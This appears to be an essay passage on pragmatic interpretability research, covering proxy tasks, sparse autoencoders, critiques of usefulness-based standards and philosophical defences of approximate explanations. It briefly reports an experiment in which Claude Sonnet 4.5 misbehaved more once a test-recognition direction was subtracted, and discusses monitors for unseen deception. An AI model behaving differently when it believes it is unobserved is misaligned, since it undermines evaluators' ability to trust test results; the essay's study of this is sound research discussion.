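When several explanations fit a network and researchers have no theory for choosing between them, they could ask which one is useful instead of which one is true. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* explains why Nanda's team has made this change. The team no longer aims to reverse-engineer whole networks. It judges its research by proxy tasks, which have measurable results and should track progress towards a longer-term goal. For example, if the goal is to stop future models from thinking they are being tested, a suitable proxy task is to make a current model less aware that it is being tested.

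In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk about the post, Nanda says proxy tasks help researchers find out what is true as well as what is useful, because "It's really, really easy to fool yourself when doing research". His team worked on SAEs for most of 2024. In the first half of the year, it tried to make them reconstruct activations more accurately, and he doesn't think he learned much from this. The team learned more when it used SAEs for particular tasks. They were good at suggesting new hypotheses, but did worse than simpler methods when researchers already had a concept in mind.

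Success on a task doesn't always show why a method worked. Claude Sonnet 4.5's misbehaviour rose from 0 to 8 per cent after the subtraction, as would be expected if the model had stopped recognising tests. The same rise would also be expected if the subtraction had just made the model less careful, in which case the original 0 per cent might have been accurate. Subtracting other directions of the same size would help to separate these explanations. Although the purpose here was practical, people can't judge how useful the result was without knowing whether the model had stopped recognising tests.

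The essay *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* argues that understanding a model and improving a metric are separate goals, and that researchers who pursue both will end up pursuing only the metric, because progress on it is easier to show. It recommends committing to one or the other, which seems too strict, since Nanda's team learned something real about SAEs by seeing them fail on practical tasks. A commenter on the team's post worried instead about discoveries whose uses nobody can foresee, and asked readers to imagine Newton or Darwin trying to predict what their theories would be good for. If interpretability still lacks a theory comparable to thermodynamics, judging research by near-term tasks might delay it. But thermodynamics owes a lot to Carnot's practical interest in steam engines.

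Oh (2024), in *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability*, makes a philosophical case for imperfect explanations. Oh considers scientists who train a model to predict a natural phenomenon, then use a simpler explanation of the model to learn about the phenomenon. Oh argues that the explanation can produce scientific knowledge even though, as critics object, it only approximates the model. Scientists must acknowledge the explanation's limits and test it against evidence. Suppose it suggests that a certain gene contributes to a disease. Biologists can switch the gene off in the laboratory, and their finding will hold even if the model never used the gene as the explanation described.

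This defence doesn't carry over easily to AI safety, where the model itself is the phenomenon being studied. If an explanation is wrong about a language model, there is no gene or disease it might still be right about. Oh excludes generative models and proprietary systems from the argument. The two conditions still make sense for language models, but the evidence has to come from interventions, behaviour or training data.

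Lee and colleagues ask for more than usefulness. They want interpretability claims to be falsifiable, reproducible across runs and inputs, and able to predict failures that nobody has seen yet. They think many current claims fall short, because changing a feature often affects several behaviours or has different effects on similar inputs. These standards don't require a network to have only one explanation. Both explanations of the toy XOR network were falsifiable, and removing a single unit showed that each was incomplete. If two explanations pass every test anyone can think of, it makes little difference which one a researcher uses for the cases those tests cover.

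Whether the explanation of how an instrument works is correct can make a large difference in cases outside the tests. A monitor for a kind of deception that nobody has observed has no record of success to justify trusting it. Its developers have to predict how it will perform from their explanation of how it works, and if that explanation is wrong, the prediction may be wrong too.
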